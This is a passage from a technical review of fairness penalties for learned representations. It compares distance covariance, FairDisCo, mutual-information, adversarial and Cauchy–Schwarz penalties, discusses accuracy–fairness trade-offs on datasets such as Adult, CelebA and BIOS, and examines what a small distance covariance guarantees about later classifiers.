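The 2019 paper on high-dimensional metrics recommends computing the measure separately for each coordinate and summing the results. In the example, this restores the difference in spreads to 0.183. However, the sum misses dependence that appears only in combinations of coordinates, as in the earlier example where gender was independent of each of the two coordinates but determined by both together. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* therefore divides the vector into groups of coordinates,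 which catches nonlinear dependence within each group but requires the designer to choose the groups.

### Mutual information, maximal correlation and adversaries

Mutual information does not change under any reversible transformation of R. In the earlier representation, with 512 coordinates of noise and one recording gender, dCov² is only 0.0039, but the mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two equal groups. Stretching the noise would not lower the mutual information.

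The difficulty is computing it. Liu and colleagues describe two upper bounds that earlier methods minimise instead. One measures how far the encoder's output distribution for each person is from a fixed distribution, usually the standard normal. It is easy to compute, but it also bounds the total information that R carries about the input:

$$I(R;X,Z)=I(R;Z)+I(R;X\mid Z)$$

The second term is information about the person beyond their gender, which the prediction head needs. Minimising the bound can therefore make the representation less useful. A tighter bound avoids this, but it requires a second network to learn the probability of each gender given R.

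Maximal correlation is the largest Pearson correlation obtainable between any function of R and any function of Z. It is zero only under independence, and it equals 1 for the coordinate that is 0 for men and ±1 for women, because its absolute value matches gender exactly. For two groups, the best function of R is the probability P(Z = 1 | R), and the squared maximal correlation is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(P(Z=1\mid R)\big)}{pq}$$

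Computing it therefore amounts to training a good gender classifier on R.

Adversarial training uses a second network, the adversary, which learns to predict the sensitive attribute Z from the representation R while the encoder learns to make it fail. If the adversary's average cross-entropy loss is L, then the mutual information I(R; Z) is at least H(Z) − L, where H(Z) is the entropy of Z. This is only a lower bound, so an adversary that is too small or has not adapted to the encoder's latest changes makes the dependence look smaller than it is.

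Distance covariance can be seen as an adversary with a fixed recipe. Score a vector r by its average distance to group 0 minus its average distance to group 1:

$$h(r)=\mathbb E|r-R_0|-\mathbb E|r-R_1|$$

The average score is $a_{10}-a_{11}$ in group 1 and $a_{00}-a_{10}$ in group 0, and the difference between these averages equals the energy distance. Sejdinovic and colleagues give the general principle that MMD is the largest gap in average score that any function in a certain class can achieve. The best function in that class has a formula, so the penalty always uses the best function for the current encoder, and training needs no second network. A trained adversary can learn functions outside the class, such as one that depends only on the single gender coordinate and not on the 512 noisy ones. Experiments are needed to determine which approach leaves less leakage.

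### FairDisCo uses the name for a different measure

FairDisCo, the 2022 method of Liu and colleagues, has a penalty that they call distance covariance and attribute to Székely and colleagues. As noted earlier, it is in fact the squared gap between probability densities:

$$V^2(R,Z)=\sum_{z}\int\big|p(r,z)-p(r)\,p(z)\big|^2\,dr$$

For two groups with shares p and q and densities p₁ and p₀, this becomes

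$$V^2=2p^2q^2\int\big|p_1(r)-p_0(r)\big|^2\,dr$$

FairDisCo's measure has the same factor 2p²q² as the 2007 measure, but with the integral in place of the energy distance. Both measures are zero only under independence. Doubling every vector doubles the energy distance, but it divides the integral by 2⁸ = 256 for FairDisCo's eight coordinates, because the densities spread over a larger volume. An encoder can therefore lower the 2007 measure by shrinking its vectors and FairDisCo's by stretching them.

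When written in terms of characteristic functions, the density gap weights all frequencies equally. Distance correlation, as defined in 2007, gives the most weight to frequencies near zero, so it emphasises broad differences between groups over fine ones.

The density gap also requires a density, which a finite set of vectors doesn't have. FairDisCo gets one from a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a normal distribution for person i, with a mean vector μᵢ and a vector of variances σᵢ². The integral of the product of two normal densities has a closed form, so

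$$\int|p_1-p_0|^2\,dr=\overline{N}_{11}+\overline{N}_{00}-2\,\overline{N}_{10}$$

where each $\overline N$ is an average, over pairs of people from the two groups in its subscript, of the normal density with variances σᵢ² + σⱼ² evaluated at μᵢ − μⱼ. This is similar to MMD with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth the encoder itself sets for each pair. Liu and colleagues prove that the exact Gaussian MMD between the two groups' densities has the same form with some extra variance added. Their penalty is the limit, after rescaling, as the kernel's own bandwidth goes to zero. Despite its name, then, it is closer to a Gaussian-kernel MMD than to the measure in the rest of this literature.

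The full loss combines three parts:

$$\text{reconstruction loss}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(r\mid x,z)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big)+\beta V^2$$

The middle term keeps each person's distribution close to a standard normal, which limits stretching. The decoder receives Z separately, so R does not need to encode gender for reconstruction. But the encoder also uses Z, so the finished system needs each person's gender as an input.

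Liu and colleagues tested FairDisCo on the Adult data, which cover 45,222 people from the 1994 US census, by predicting whether each person earned more than $50,000. They measured utility by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. FairDisCo's AUC was 14.9% higher than that of the best rival, an adversarial method, and its demographic-parity gap was smaller (0.0064 versus 0.0110). On a second dataset, of hospital patients, the methods had similar trade-offs between parity and AUC because the label was almost unrelated to the sensitive attribute, age group.

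They also prove that mutual information is at least (1 − ln 2)/τ times V², where τ is an upper bound on the densities. They present this as an advantage because V² gives a tighter bound on the covariance between functions of R and Z. For a penalty, it is also a weakness, because a low V² does not imply low mutual information. Doubling the vectors, for example, divides V² by 256 but leaves mutual information unchanged. In their experiments, however, both fell as β rose, with a correlation of 0.89 between them.

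### PdFairDisCo adds the label

FairDisCo does not use the class labels, so its encoder has no reason to favour information that helps with a particular prediction. Yamada and colleagues address this in PdFairDisCo ("predictive FairDisCo") by adding α times a triplet loss:

$$\max\big(0,\;|R_a-R_+|-|R_a-R_-|+m\big)$$

Here R₊ belongs to the same class as R_a, and R₋ belongs to a different one. The loss is zero once R₋ is farther from R_a than R₊ is by at least the margin m. The fairness penalty is still the density gap.

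They trained random forests on the finished vectors from four datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The equalised-odds gap below is the sum of the differences between women and men in true-positive and false-positive rates, in points, so it can exceed 100:

| Data | FairDisCo: accuracy / gap | PdFairDisCo: accuracy / gap | Plain autoencoder: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 79.8% / 32.9 | 83.5% / 6.6 | 81.3% / 9.9 |
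| COMPAS | 58.5% / 17.0 | 63.2% / 15.4 | 62.9% / 39.9 |
| Credit card default | 78.9% / 2.6 | 80.0% / 2.7 | 79.4% / 3.5 |
| German credit | 68.7% / 43.9 | 70.7% / 52.2 | 76.2% / 37.8 |

PdFairDisCo was more accurate than FairDisCo on all four. On Adult, FairDisCo's equalised-odds gap was three times that of an autoencoder with no fairness penalty, which is possible because the density gap targets marginal independence rather than equalised odds. PdFairDisCo's improvement is partly due to tuning, since Yamada and colleagues chose α by the equalised-odds gap on validation data.

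The plain autoencoder did best on both measures on the German data, which contain only 1,000 people. The gap had a standard deviation of 11 to 22 points between runs, so the ranking on fairness is uncertain. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the extra loss terms make training unstable on so few samples.

### One comparison in which only the penalty changes

Most comparisons between these methods also change the network or the rest of the loss. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* holds them fixed in an experiment on the Adult data, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Its own penalty uses the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence between the groups' predictions:

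$$D_{CS}=\log\!\int p_1^2+\log\!\int p_0^2-2\log\!\int p_1p_0$$

These are the three integrals that appear when FairDisCo's squared gap is multiplied out. Taking logarithms cancels the effect of scale, so stretching the predictions doesn't lower the divergence between the densities. The paper estimates the integrals with a Gaussian kernel, which again requires a bandwidth.

The results are averages over ten runs, in per cent or percentage points. The last column is the difference between women and men in the share of actual high earners that the classifier recognises:

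| Penalty | Accuracy | AUC | Demographic-parity gap | True-positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 90.8 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| MMD | 81.9 | 85.3 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9 | 87.3 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Mutual information (Prejudice Remover) | 81.8 | 85.4 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Maximal correlation | 80.1 | 84.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| Distance covariance | 82.3 | 85.4 | 4.8 | 12.4 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz | 83.3 | 90.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

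Distance covariance cut the demographic-parity gap by 71% and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The remaining gap was the largest among the penalties in the table, and HSIC did better on both accuracy and parity. Maximal correlation was the least accurate and varied most between runs, which the paper attributes to its neural estimator. In a separate test, an adversary reduced accuracy to 81.6% and left an average demographic-parity gap of 16.3 points (standard deviation 7.5), hardly smaller than with no penalty.

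The paper argues that its own divergence is more closely related to differences in group rates than average distances between predictions are. The penalty weight could equally explain the result. Each row is a single point on a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and a larger λ might have given distance covariance a smaller gap with some further loss of accuracy. The paper lists the weights it tried for HSIC, from 0.1 to 1,000, but none for distance covariance. Since the two measures differ only in their kernels, comparing their full trade-off curves would be more informative than comparing two points.

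The tables also appear to contain errors. The standard deviations for distance covariance's two gaps, 1.67 and 1.44, are identical to those for an unrelated method that adjusts predictions after training. The text describes another penalty, based on a general estimator of mutual information, but the results have no row for it.

Even if all the numbers are right, they come from one dataset with one binary attribute. Every penalty except MMD acted on the predictions, and each prediction is a single number, so the experiment doesn't test how distance covariance compares with the other penalties on a representation with hundreds of coordinates, where distance covariance is least sensitive to nonlinear dependence.

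## What the penalty costs in accuracy

An encoder that hides a sensitive attribute usually predicts the class less accurately. Some of this drop in accuracy comes from the data and affects every method. The rest depends on the penalty, its weight and the network. Published results don't separate the two, and some come from comparing the penalised network with a reference model that also differs in other ways.

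### Errors that demographic parity forces

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and a share b₀ of one group and b₁ of the other belongs to class 1. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that the error rates of any predictor with demographic parity satisfy

$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\;\ge\;|b_1-b_0|$$

If 30% of a group belongs to class 1 and the predictor labels 45% of the group as class 1, at least 15% of its predictions for that group are wrong. In general, a group's error rate is at least |b − r|, where b is the share of the group that belongs to class 1 and r is the share that the predictor labels as class 1. Demographic parity makes r the same in both groups, so the two error rates add up to at least |b₀ − r| + |b₁ − r|, which can't be smaller than |b₀ − b₁|.

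In the earlier example, 30% of the women and 60% of the men were surgeons, so under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 30 points. The parity predictor labelled 45% of each group as surgeons and misclassified 15% of each, which meets this minimum. If R is marginally independent of the sensitive attribute, every head on R satisfies demographic parity, so none can achieve a lower sum.

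The bound does not depend on group sizes, so overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in a small group. If women made up 5% of the data, a predictor could classify every man correctly and label 60% of the women as surgeons. It would satisfy demographic parity with an overall accuracy of 98.5% but misclassify 30% of the women.

The same argument covers approximate parity. If the shares labelled as surgeons differ by 10 points, the minimum falls from 30 points to 20.

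Equalised odds has no such minimum, because a perfect predictor satisfies it. The same is true of accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in both groups. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses accuracy parity as an alternative to demographic parity. But real networks aren't perfect, and conditional independence can reduce their accuracy too. When a biography is ambiguous, gender may help to predict the occupation, and an encoder that hides gender within each occupation removes that clue.

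### When the class reveals the group

Accuracy and independence conflict most when the class determines the group, as a person's identity determines their recorded gender. Öztürk and colleagues explain why, using face recognition as the example. If a person's identity can be determined from the vector R, so can their gender, but independence requires that R carry no information about gender. Removing gender from R must therefore make people harder to recognise.

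A weaker version holds when the class only partly predicts the group. A representation that reveals the class exactly carries at least as much information about the group as the class does. In the surgeon example, where the group is gender, that minimum is 0.067 bits, and 1 bit would reveal gender completely.

Öztürk and colleagues measured the cost for face vectors. Their system accepts two sets of photographs as the same person if the vectors are similar enough, with a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people. They then recorded how many genuine pairs it accepted at different levels of leakage, measured by the most successful of several gender classifiers, where guessing scores 50%:

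| Gender leakage | Genuine pairs accepted |
|---|---|
| 96% (nothing removed) | 97.6% |
| At most 70% | 95.2% |
| At most 60% | 94.2% |
| At most 55% | 92.1% |
| At most 52.5% | 82.4% |

Reducing leakage from 96% to 55% lowered accuracy by only 5.5 points, but removing the next 2.5 points of leakage lowered it by another 9.7. Leakage close to 50% doesn't contradict the argument above, because recognition was no longer perfect and the gender classifiers were tested on people they had not seen in training. The method trains against a classifier and doesn't use distance covariance, so a distance covariance penalty could produce a different tradeoff between leakage and accuracy.

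### Results on five datasets

Shi and colleagues tested their conditional penalty on tables, texts and photographs. For the texts and photographs, they trained the encoder and head on fixed features from an existing network.

They report two gaps, which we call the recognition gap and the score gap. The recognition gap is the root mean square, across classes, of the difference between the groups in the share of a class's members that the model classifies correctly. With two classes, it is zero only under equalised odds. The score gap is the largest difference between the two groups' cumulative distributions of predicted probabilities. With two classes, it is the largest demographic-parity gap that any decision threshold could produce.

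Each cell gives the reference model without a penalty, then the penalised network, in per cent or percentage points:

| Data and task | Sensitive attribute | Accuracy | Recognition gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: high income | Gender | 77.7 → 79.2 | 3.6 → 3.4 | 12.5 → 7.3 |
| Bank: takes a term deposit | Age, split at 25 | 90.7 → 90.6 | 2.4 → 2.3 | 11.3 → 8.2 |
| BIOS: occupation | Gender | 79.8 → 77.9 | 15.6 → 9.0 | 6.7 → 6.2 |
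| MOJI: happy or sad tweet | Dialect | 71.2 → 74.6 | 39.0 → 10.5 | 39.9 → 8.4 |
| CelebA: young | Gender | 85.0 → 79.5 | 26.7 → 2.4 | 49.7 → 11.1 |
| CelebA: smiling | Gender | 80.5 → 77.8 | 7.7 → 5.4 | 16.6 → 7.1 |
| CelebA: wavy hair | Gender | 83.5 → 80.1 | 29.1 → 3.5 | 48.1 → 18.0 |

BIOS is the set of biographies from the earlier sections, and CelebA contains the celebrity photographs.

The largest loss in the table is 5.5 points, for recognising young people in CelebA. Some of this loss was avoidable, since a conditional version of Madras and colleagues' adversarial method, which Shi and colleagues trained for comparison, kept 82.1% accuracy on the same task. Its recognition gap was 2.2 points and its score gap 11.9. The distance covariance penalty did better than this method at predicting whether annotators had called someone attractive, with 75.5% accuracy and a recognition gap of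 2.9 points, compared with 74.7% and 8.4 points. On the biographies, the adversarial method from *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* did slightly better than distance covariance on all three measures, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

A penalty can also lower accuracy when the recognition gap is already small. With black hair as the sensitive attribute and smiling as the task, the gap was only 0.6 points without the penalty. After training with the penalty, accuracy was 1.2 points lower and the gap had risen to 1.1 points. Accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs, so the loss may be noise, but there was no gain in fairness.

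The joint penalty on gender, black hair and pale skin reduced accuracy less than the penalty on gender alone. With the joint penalty, accuracy was 81.8% on the young task and 82.7% on wavy hair, compared with 79.5% and 80.1% with the gender penalty. The joint penalty also left larger gaps between women and men, so accuracy was higher at least partly because less information about gender was removed.

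### When accuracy rises

On Adult and MOJI the penalised network was more accurate than the reference. Neither result shows that fairness was free.

On Adult and Bank, the reference is logistic regression, a linear model, while the penalised network has a deep encoder. The 1.6-point rise on Adult therefore mixes the effect of the penalty with that of a different model. The reference also seems weak, because in the previous section's fixed-network comparison, a network without a penalty reached 85.6% on Adult, and adding a distance covariance penalty on its predictions lowered this to 82.3%. A proper reference would be the same encoder and head with λ = 0.

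The encoder's depth and width affect accuracy on the biographies as well. When Shi and colleagues varied them at a fixed penalty weight, accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 78.9%. This 1.4-point range is most of the size of the 1.9-point difference between the reference and the penalised network.

The rise on MOJI, a collection of tweets, comes from the link between dialect and sentiment in the training data. The groups are tweets in African-American English and in Standard American English. In training, 80% of the tweets in African-American English are happy and 80% of those in Standard American English are sad, so a network can classify 80% of the training tweets correctly using only dialect.

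The test tweets appear to have been balanced. If they had the same mix as the training tweets, a classifier with 74.6% accuracy that treated both dialects alike within each sentiment class would label tweets happy at rates about 29 points apart for the two dialects. The measured score gap was only 8.4 points. In balanced data, dialect doesn't predict sentiment, so a network that relies on dialect loses accuracy, and a penalty that discourages this reliance can improve accuracy.

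On tweets with the original mix, the penalty would probably have lowered accuracy. If the recognition gap is the same for happy and sad tweets, the unpenalised model correctly classifies about 91% of the tweets that fit the training pattern and 52% of the others. These groups make up 80% and 20% of the data, so its overall accuracy would be 83%. The same calculation gives 78% for the penalised network. The penalty therefore lowers accuracy by 5 points if the link between dialect and sentiment persists where the classifier is used, and raises it by 3 points if the link disappears.

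### The gaps that remain on photographs of faces

The six photograph tasks on which Huang and Liu penalised the predictions comprise four from CelebA and two from UTKFace, a set of about 20,000 faces. In the table, each cell gives accuracy, then the equalised-odds gap (the average of the gaps within the two classes), then the demographic-parity gap. Dist-Fair is the distance-correlation method of Guo and colleagues, which Huang and Liu trained as a baseline:

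| Task / sensitive attribute | No penalty | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty | Dist-Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive / gender | 82.2 / 20.5 / 39.7 | 80.6 / 0.6 / 24.1 | 80.3 / 0.3 / 24.4 | 70.7 / 13.1 / 26.2 |
| Wavy hair / gender | 83.1 / 19.2 / 31.0 | 81.8 / 1.1 / 17.7 | 80.5 / 0.9 / 16.0 | 67.5 / 13.8 / 14.7 |
| Attractive / young | 82.1 / 22.9 / 46.1 | 78.8 / 7.5 / 34.4 | 78.7 / 4.2 / 28.4 | 71.6 / 8.9 / 26.2 |
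| Attractive / gender and young | 82.1 / 24.4 / 34.6 | 77.5 / 8.1 / 23.3 | 77.7 / 7.8 / 23.5 | 71.1 / 18.9 / 24.1 |
| Age / gender (UTKFace) | 80.8 / 9.2 / 18.9 | 81.4 / 0.8 / 12.1 | 80.8 / 0.7 / 11.5 | 58.5 / 1.4 / 1.2 |
| Age / ethnicity (UTKFace) | 82.2 / 14.7 / 25.7 | 78.1 / 1.3 / 9.9 | 79.8 / 1.2 / 11.8 | 59.1 / 1.8 / 1.5 |

Apart from Dist-Fair, these models share one architecture, so the reference model without a penalty is a fairer baseline than logistic regression. The marginal penalty lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points in five tasks. In the sixth, accuracy rose by 0.6 points, which is within the noise. The two UTKFace rows are for the same task, and the sensitive attribute plays no part in training without a penalty. Their reference accuracies should agree, but they differ by 1.4 points.

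Large demographic-parity gaps remain in most tasks, even under the marginal penalty. For attractiveness and gender, the size of the remaining gap is easy to explain. In the test data, annotators called 65.2% of the women attractive and 24.8% of the men, a difference of 40.4 points. (The paper's table of group sizes has its row and column headings swapped, which is clear because the row totals stay the same when only the sensitive attribute changes.) If a classifier satisfies equalised odds, it has one true-positive rate and one false-positive rate for both groups, and its demographic-parity gap is

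$$(\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate})\times|b_1-b_0|$$

The two classes are almost equally large, so an accuracy of 80.3% means that the true and false positive rates differ by about 0.61. The expected gap is then 0.61 × 40.4 = 24.5 points, and the gap under the conditional penalty was 24.4. The marginal penalty gave nearly the same gap, and the three rival methods with the same architecture had gaps between 24.7 and 25.2 points. A classifier could have a smaller gap at this accuracy only if it treated women and men in the same class differently.

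We can't tell from Zhao and Gordon's bound how much accuracy the network would lose under exact parity. Men make up 38.6% of the test photographs, so the minimum overall error under parity is 0.386 × 40.4, or 15.6%, which is lower than the unpenalised network's error of 17.8%. The bound counts only the errors that parity requires, and a real network makes others for reasons unrelated to gender.

Dist-Fair did much worse. On UTKFace its accuracy was 58.5% and 59.1%. Assigning every photograph to the larger age class would score 59.4% and leave both gaps at zero, so Dist-Fair's small gaps there are worth little. On CelebA it was about 11 to 16 points less accurate than the reference, and its equalised-odds gap was larger than the marginal penalty's in all four tasks.

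This is weak evidence against distance correlation itself. Dist-Fair uses a variational autoencoder, which also has to reconstruct the photograph, while every other method in the comparison uses an ordinary classifier. Huang and Liu's marginal penalty is also based on sample distances and kept most of the accuracy, so the architecture or its tuning is a more likely cause of the lost accuracy.

### Reading a trade-off curve

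A single pair of accuracy and fairness values says little about a method, because another penalty weight would have given another pair. Training with many weights and plotting the results gives a trade-off curve. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, define the ideal curve as the lowest prediction loss that any encoder and head can achieve for each limit on dependence:

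$$\min_{g,\,f}\;\mathbb E\big[\ell(Y,f(g(X)))\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad D(g(X),Z)\le\varepsilon$$

No network can do better than this curve, and trained networks usually do worse. A measured curve therefore describes one method with one architecture and training schedule. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that most methods find only one or a few points and aren't designed to characterise the whole curve.

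Every minimiser of the penalised loss lies on the ideal curve, but varying λ may not reach every point of the curve. Suppose only three networks are possible, with prediction losses of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.60 and dependences of 0.10, 0.06 and 0. The second has the lowest prediction loss if dependence must not exceed 0.06. But its penalised loss is lower than the first's only when λ is above 2, and lower than the third's only when λ is below ⅓, so no value of λ makes it the minimiser. A gap in a measured curve may therefore come from the form of the penalised loss rather than from trying too few values of λ.

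For the biographies, Shi and colleagues report five weights, with five runs each:

| λ | Accuracy | Recognition gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no penalty | 79.8% | 15.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.11 | 78.8% | 12.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.43 | 77.8% | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 71.7% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 2.33 | 62.3% | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| 9 | 48.5% | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Giving up the first 2 points of accuracy reduced the recognition gap by 6 points, but giving up the next 6 reduced it by less than 1 more. The network with λ = 2.33 is worse than the one with λ = 1 on every measure, so there is no reason to choose it. The differences between their gaps are within the noise, but the 9-point difference in accuracy is not. The score gap barely changed until accuracy had collapsed, which is plausible because the penalty acts within occupations and the score gap is a marginal measure.

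Huang and Liu plotted full curves for two income datasets, with ten runs at each starting value of λ, and their penalties were among the best methods on those datasets. For the photographs, they plotted only one point per method.

### Penalising the representation or the output

Shi and colleagues also tested on the biographies whether it is cheaper to penalise the representation or the output of the head. Both versions used the ordinary prediction loss, a conditional penalty and λ = 0.43:

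| Penalty on | Accuracy | Recognition gap | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 77.85% | 8.97 | 6.52 |
| Output | 64.78% | 5.12 | 7.76 |

An equal λ doesn't make the two penalties equally strong, so the 13 points of accuracy saved by penalising the representation instead of the output may not come from the choice of target. The representation has 768 coordinates and the output has 28, and dCov² grows in proportion to the size of the vectors. The encoder can also lower the penalty on R just by shrinking its vectors, whereas shrinking the output worsens the prediction loss, so the same λ puts more pressure on the predictions. The smaller recognition gap under the output penalty fits this explanation.

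It is better to compare the two versions at similar accuracy. In the sweep above, the representation penalty with λ = 2.33 gave 62.3% accuracy, close to the output penalty's 64.8%. Its recognition gap was 8.8 points, against 5.1 for the output penalty, and its score gap was 6.3, against 7.8. Comparing them at similar recognition gaps favours the output penalty even more. The representation penalty needed λ = 9 to reduce the gap to 4.8 points, which lowered its accuracy to 48.5%.

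This comparison isn't exact either, because the networks in the sweep were also trained with the reward for dependence on the label. Few people would accept an occupation classifier that is 15 points less accurate than the reference. The useful test would apply the output penalty at a lower weight, where accuracy is around 78%, but the paper doesn't include it. Shi and colleagues describe the ablation as a comparison at one operating point. The case for penalising the representation has to depend on what happens when someone replaces the head.

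### How selection rules shape a table

When a table shows one result per method, the ranking depends partly on the rule for choosing the penalty weight. Shi and colleagues choose the weight with the smallest average gap among those that keep at least 95% of the reference accuracy, which means at least 75.8% for the biographies. In the sweep above, this rule selects λ = 0.43. Requiring 98% of the reference accuracy would select λ = 0.11, with a recognition gap of 12.0 instead of 9.4. Requiring 89% would select λ = 1, and the table would show an 8-point loss of accuracy.

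The choice to average the gaps also affects which penalty weight is selected. On Adult, the reference model's score gap is more than three times its recognition gap, so the score gap has more influence on the selection. This may partly explain why the penalty reduced the score gap by 5 points there but hardly changed the recognition gap, even though the penalty targets conditional independence.

If no weight meets the accuracy floor, the rule selects the most accurate one. On the Bank data, seven of the nine rival methods had accuracies between 59% and 73%, far below the floor of about 86%. If their validation accuracies were similarly low, their settings were selected for accuracy alone, and their gaps in the table don't show how fair these methods can be.

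Shi and colleagues summarise their tables by counting how often their method came first or second among the fairness methods, which was 30 times out of 48. Twelve of the 16 settings behind this count come from CelebA, so it mostly reflects results on one set of photographs. A lead of 0.1 points also counts the same as a lead of 10.

Öztürk and colleagues compare methods at equal leakage rather than choosing one weight. For each method, they keep every setting that no other setting beats on both leakage and recognition. But they select these settings on the test data, which they acknowledge favours methods with more settings, because the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it really is. Selecting the settings on validation data and then plotting them on test data would remove this advantage.

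## What a low value guarantees about later classifiers

The main reason to penalise the representation instead of the predictions is to restrain classifiers that somebody trains later. The argument has four premises:

1. If R is exactly independent of the sensitive attribute, every classifier that reads only R treats the groups equally.
2. If the population dCov² is small, every such classifier treats the groups nearly equally.
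3. If dCov² is small in the training batches, it is small in the population.
4. The people to whom the classifier is applied resemble the people in the training data.

The first premise is a theorem. The second holds only for certain classifiers, and the other two can fail in practice.

### Exact independence

The earlier proof that marginal independence implies demographic parity works for any head, including one trained to recover gender. In fact, any head that answers yes or no can be read as a guess at gender. If it answers yes for a share s₁ of women and s₀ of men, and yes counts as a guess of *woman*, its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of women and men it classifies correctly) is (s₁ + 1 − s₀)/2. Therefore

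$$s_1-s_0 = 2\times\text{balanced accuracy}-1$$

No classifier that uses only the representation can have a larger demographic-parity gap than the best possible classifier for predicting gender from it. If that gender classifier has a balanced accuracy of 55%, the largest possible gap is 10 percentage points. If the representation is exactly independent of gender, the gender classifier's balanced accuracy is 50%, and every classifier's gap is zero.

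The theorem covers only heads that take R as their sole input, and conditional independence gives equalised odds only for the label used in the penalty. For example, if a firm reuses the biography encoder to predict who will accept a job offer, independence within each occupation doesn't imply equalised odds for that prediction.

### From a small distance covariance to a small gap

Trained encoders don't reach exact independence, so most of the argument rests on what a small value implies. Shi and colleagues prove a bound for two groups with shares p and q. For a head h that gives each person a score h(R),

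$$\Big|\mathbb E[h(R)\mid Z=1]-\mathbb E[h(R)\mid Z=0]\Big|\;\le\;\frac{M}{2pq}\sqrt{\mathrm{dCov}^2(R,Z)}$$

M is the norm of h in the space of functions that belongs to the distance kernel k from the comparison with MMD. In that space, evaluating a function at a vector r is the same as taking an inner product, h(r) = ⟨h, k(r, ·)⟩. The bound then follows in three steps:

- Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the averages of k(R, ·) over the two groups. The gap between the groups' mean scores is |⟨h, μ₁ − μ₀⟩|.
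- By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most M times the length of μ₁ − μ₀. That length is the MMD, and Sejdinovic and colleagues showed that its square is half the energy distance. The gap is therefore at most $M\sqrt{\mathcal E/2}$.
- For two groups, $\mathcal E=\mathrm{dCov}^2/(2p^2q^2)$. Substituting this gives the bound.

The factor 1/(2pq) only cancels the weighting by group size inside dCov². It makes the bound look worse for a rare group, but the bound doesn't contain the group shares when it is written in terms of the energy distance.

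With M = 1 and equal groups, guaranteeing a gap below 5 percentage points requires a dCov² below 0.000625. If one group makes up 5% of the population, the limit drops to 0.000023. Both limits are far below 0.0019, the biased estimator's average in an earlier example with no dependence and batches of 128.

### What the norm excludes

The bound covers all heads with norm at most M, even those trained after the encoder is frozen. But the same inner product limits how abruptly such a head can change:

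$$|h(r)-h(r')|\le M\sqrt{|r-r'|}$$

If the score rises from 0 to 1 over a distance w, M is at least $1/\sqrt w$. A hard decision changes from 0 to 1 over no distance, so its norm is infinite and the bound doesn't apply directly.

For hard decisions, Shi and colleagues approximate the decision by a smooth head of norm M and add twice the approximation's average error. A larger M reduces the added error but raises the main term. If R has one coordinate and neither group's density exceeds 1, then even with the best choice of M, an energy distance of 0.001 guarantees only that a single threshold produces a gap below 12 points.

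The restriction is more severe when R has more coordinates. With d coordinates, the norm weights a head's content at frequency t by $|t|^{d+1}$, the inverse of the weight in the definition of dCov². Many common networks use ReLU units, which set negative inputs to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, so the networks' scores have kinks. A kink is generally enough to make the norm infinite when R has two or more coordinates.

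A large norm doesn't mean that a head is hard to learn, either. In the earlier representation with 512 noise coordinates and one gender coordinate, dCov² was 0.0039. A head that simply outputs the gender coordinate has a gap of 1, so by the bound its norm must be at least 8. If R contained only the gender coordinate, the same head would have a norm of 1.

### Two groups that alternate along a line

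An example shows why the second premise needs a restriction on the head. Suppose R has one coordinate and takes 200 equally common values across the whole population, 100 for women and 100 for men, alternating at equal spacing along the unit interval.

From left to right, the cumulative shares of women and men differ by 0.01 after each woman's point and agree again after the next man's point. The difference is therefore 0.01 over about half the interval. The energy distance is twice the area under the squared difference:

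$$\mathcal E = 2\times 0.01^2\times 0.5 = 0.0001$$

This gives a dCov² of 0.0000125. The distance variance of a uniform coordinate is 2/45, so dCor² is about 0.00012. Yet a classifier with 199 thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring points, identifies everyone's gender correctly. If it predicted "surgeon" for every woman and for no man, the demographic-parity gap would be 100 percentage points.

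The bound still holds, but it is useless for a score that zigzags between 0 and 1 from each point to the next. Such a score has a norm of about 200, so the bound limits the gap to 1.41, which is more than the largest possible gap of 1.

The value is low because distance covariance gives little weight to fine detail. The alternating pattern repeats every 0.01, which corresponds to a frequency of t = 628. At that frequency, the groups' characteristic functions differ by 2, the largest difference possible, but the weight is about 395,000 times lower than at t = 1. Half of the energy distance comes from the 0.005 difference between the groups' averages, not from the alternation.

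Doubling the number of points divides the energy distance by four, but a classifier with enough thresholds can still recover gender just as easily. So no positive value of dCov² is small enough to protect against every classifier. Raising distances to the power 1/3 would help, since the weight at t = 628 would be only about 5,400 times lower than at t = 1, but the penalty would still miss finer patterns.

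With enough thresholds, a classifier can also memorise the genders of any 200 people with distinct scores, but that wouldn't help it with new people. In this example, the classifier keeps working because new people follow the same pattern.

A trained encoder may never produce such fine stripes, but with long vectors the penalty can miss dependence without them. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* shows that with many coordinates, the energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. Suppose that R has 512 standard normal coordinates arranged in 256 pairs, and that the correlation within each pair is 0.2 for women and −0.2 for men. Both groups have the same means and variances, and the energy distance between them is only about 0.00125. If the groups are the same size, dCov² is about 0.00016, far below the noise in a typical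 batch. Yet a classifier that multiplies the two coordinates in each pair and adds up the products identifies gender with 99.9% accuracy, while no linear classifier exceeds about 52%.

### From training batches to the population

Averaging the unbiased estimate over many batches gives an accurate value for the training set. But training fitted the encoder to the people in that set, so their vectors may depend less on gender than new people's vectors do.

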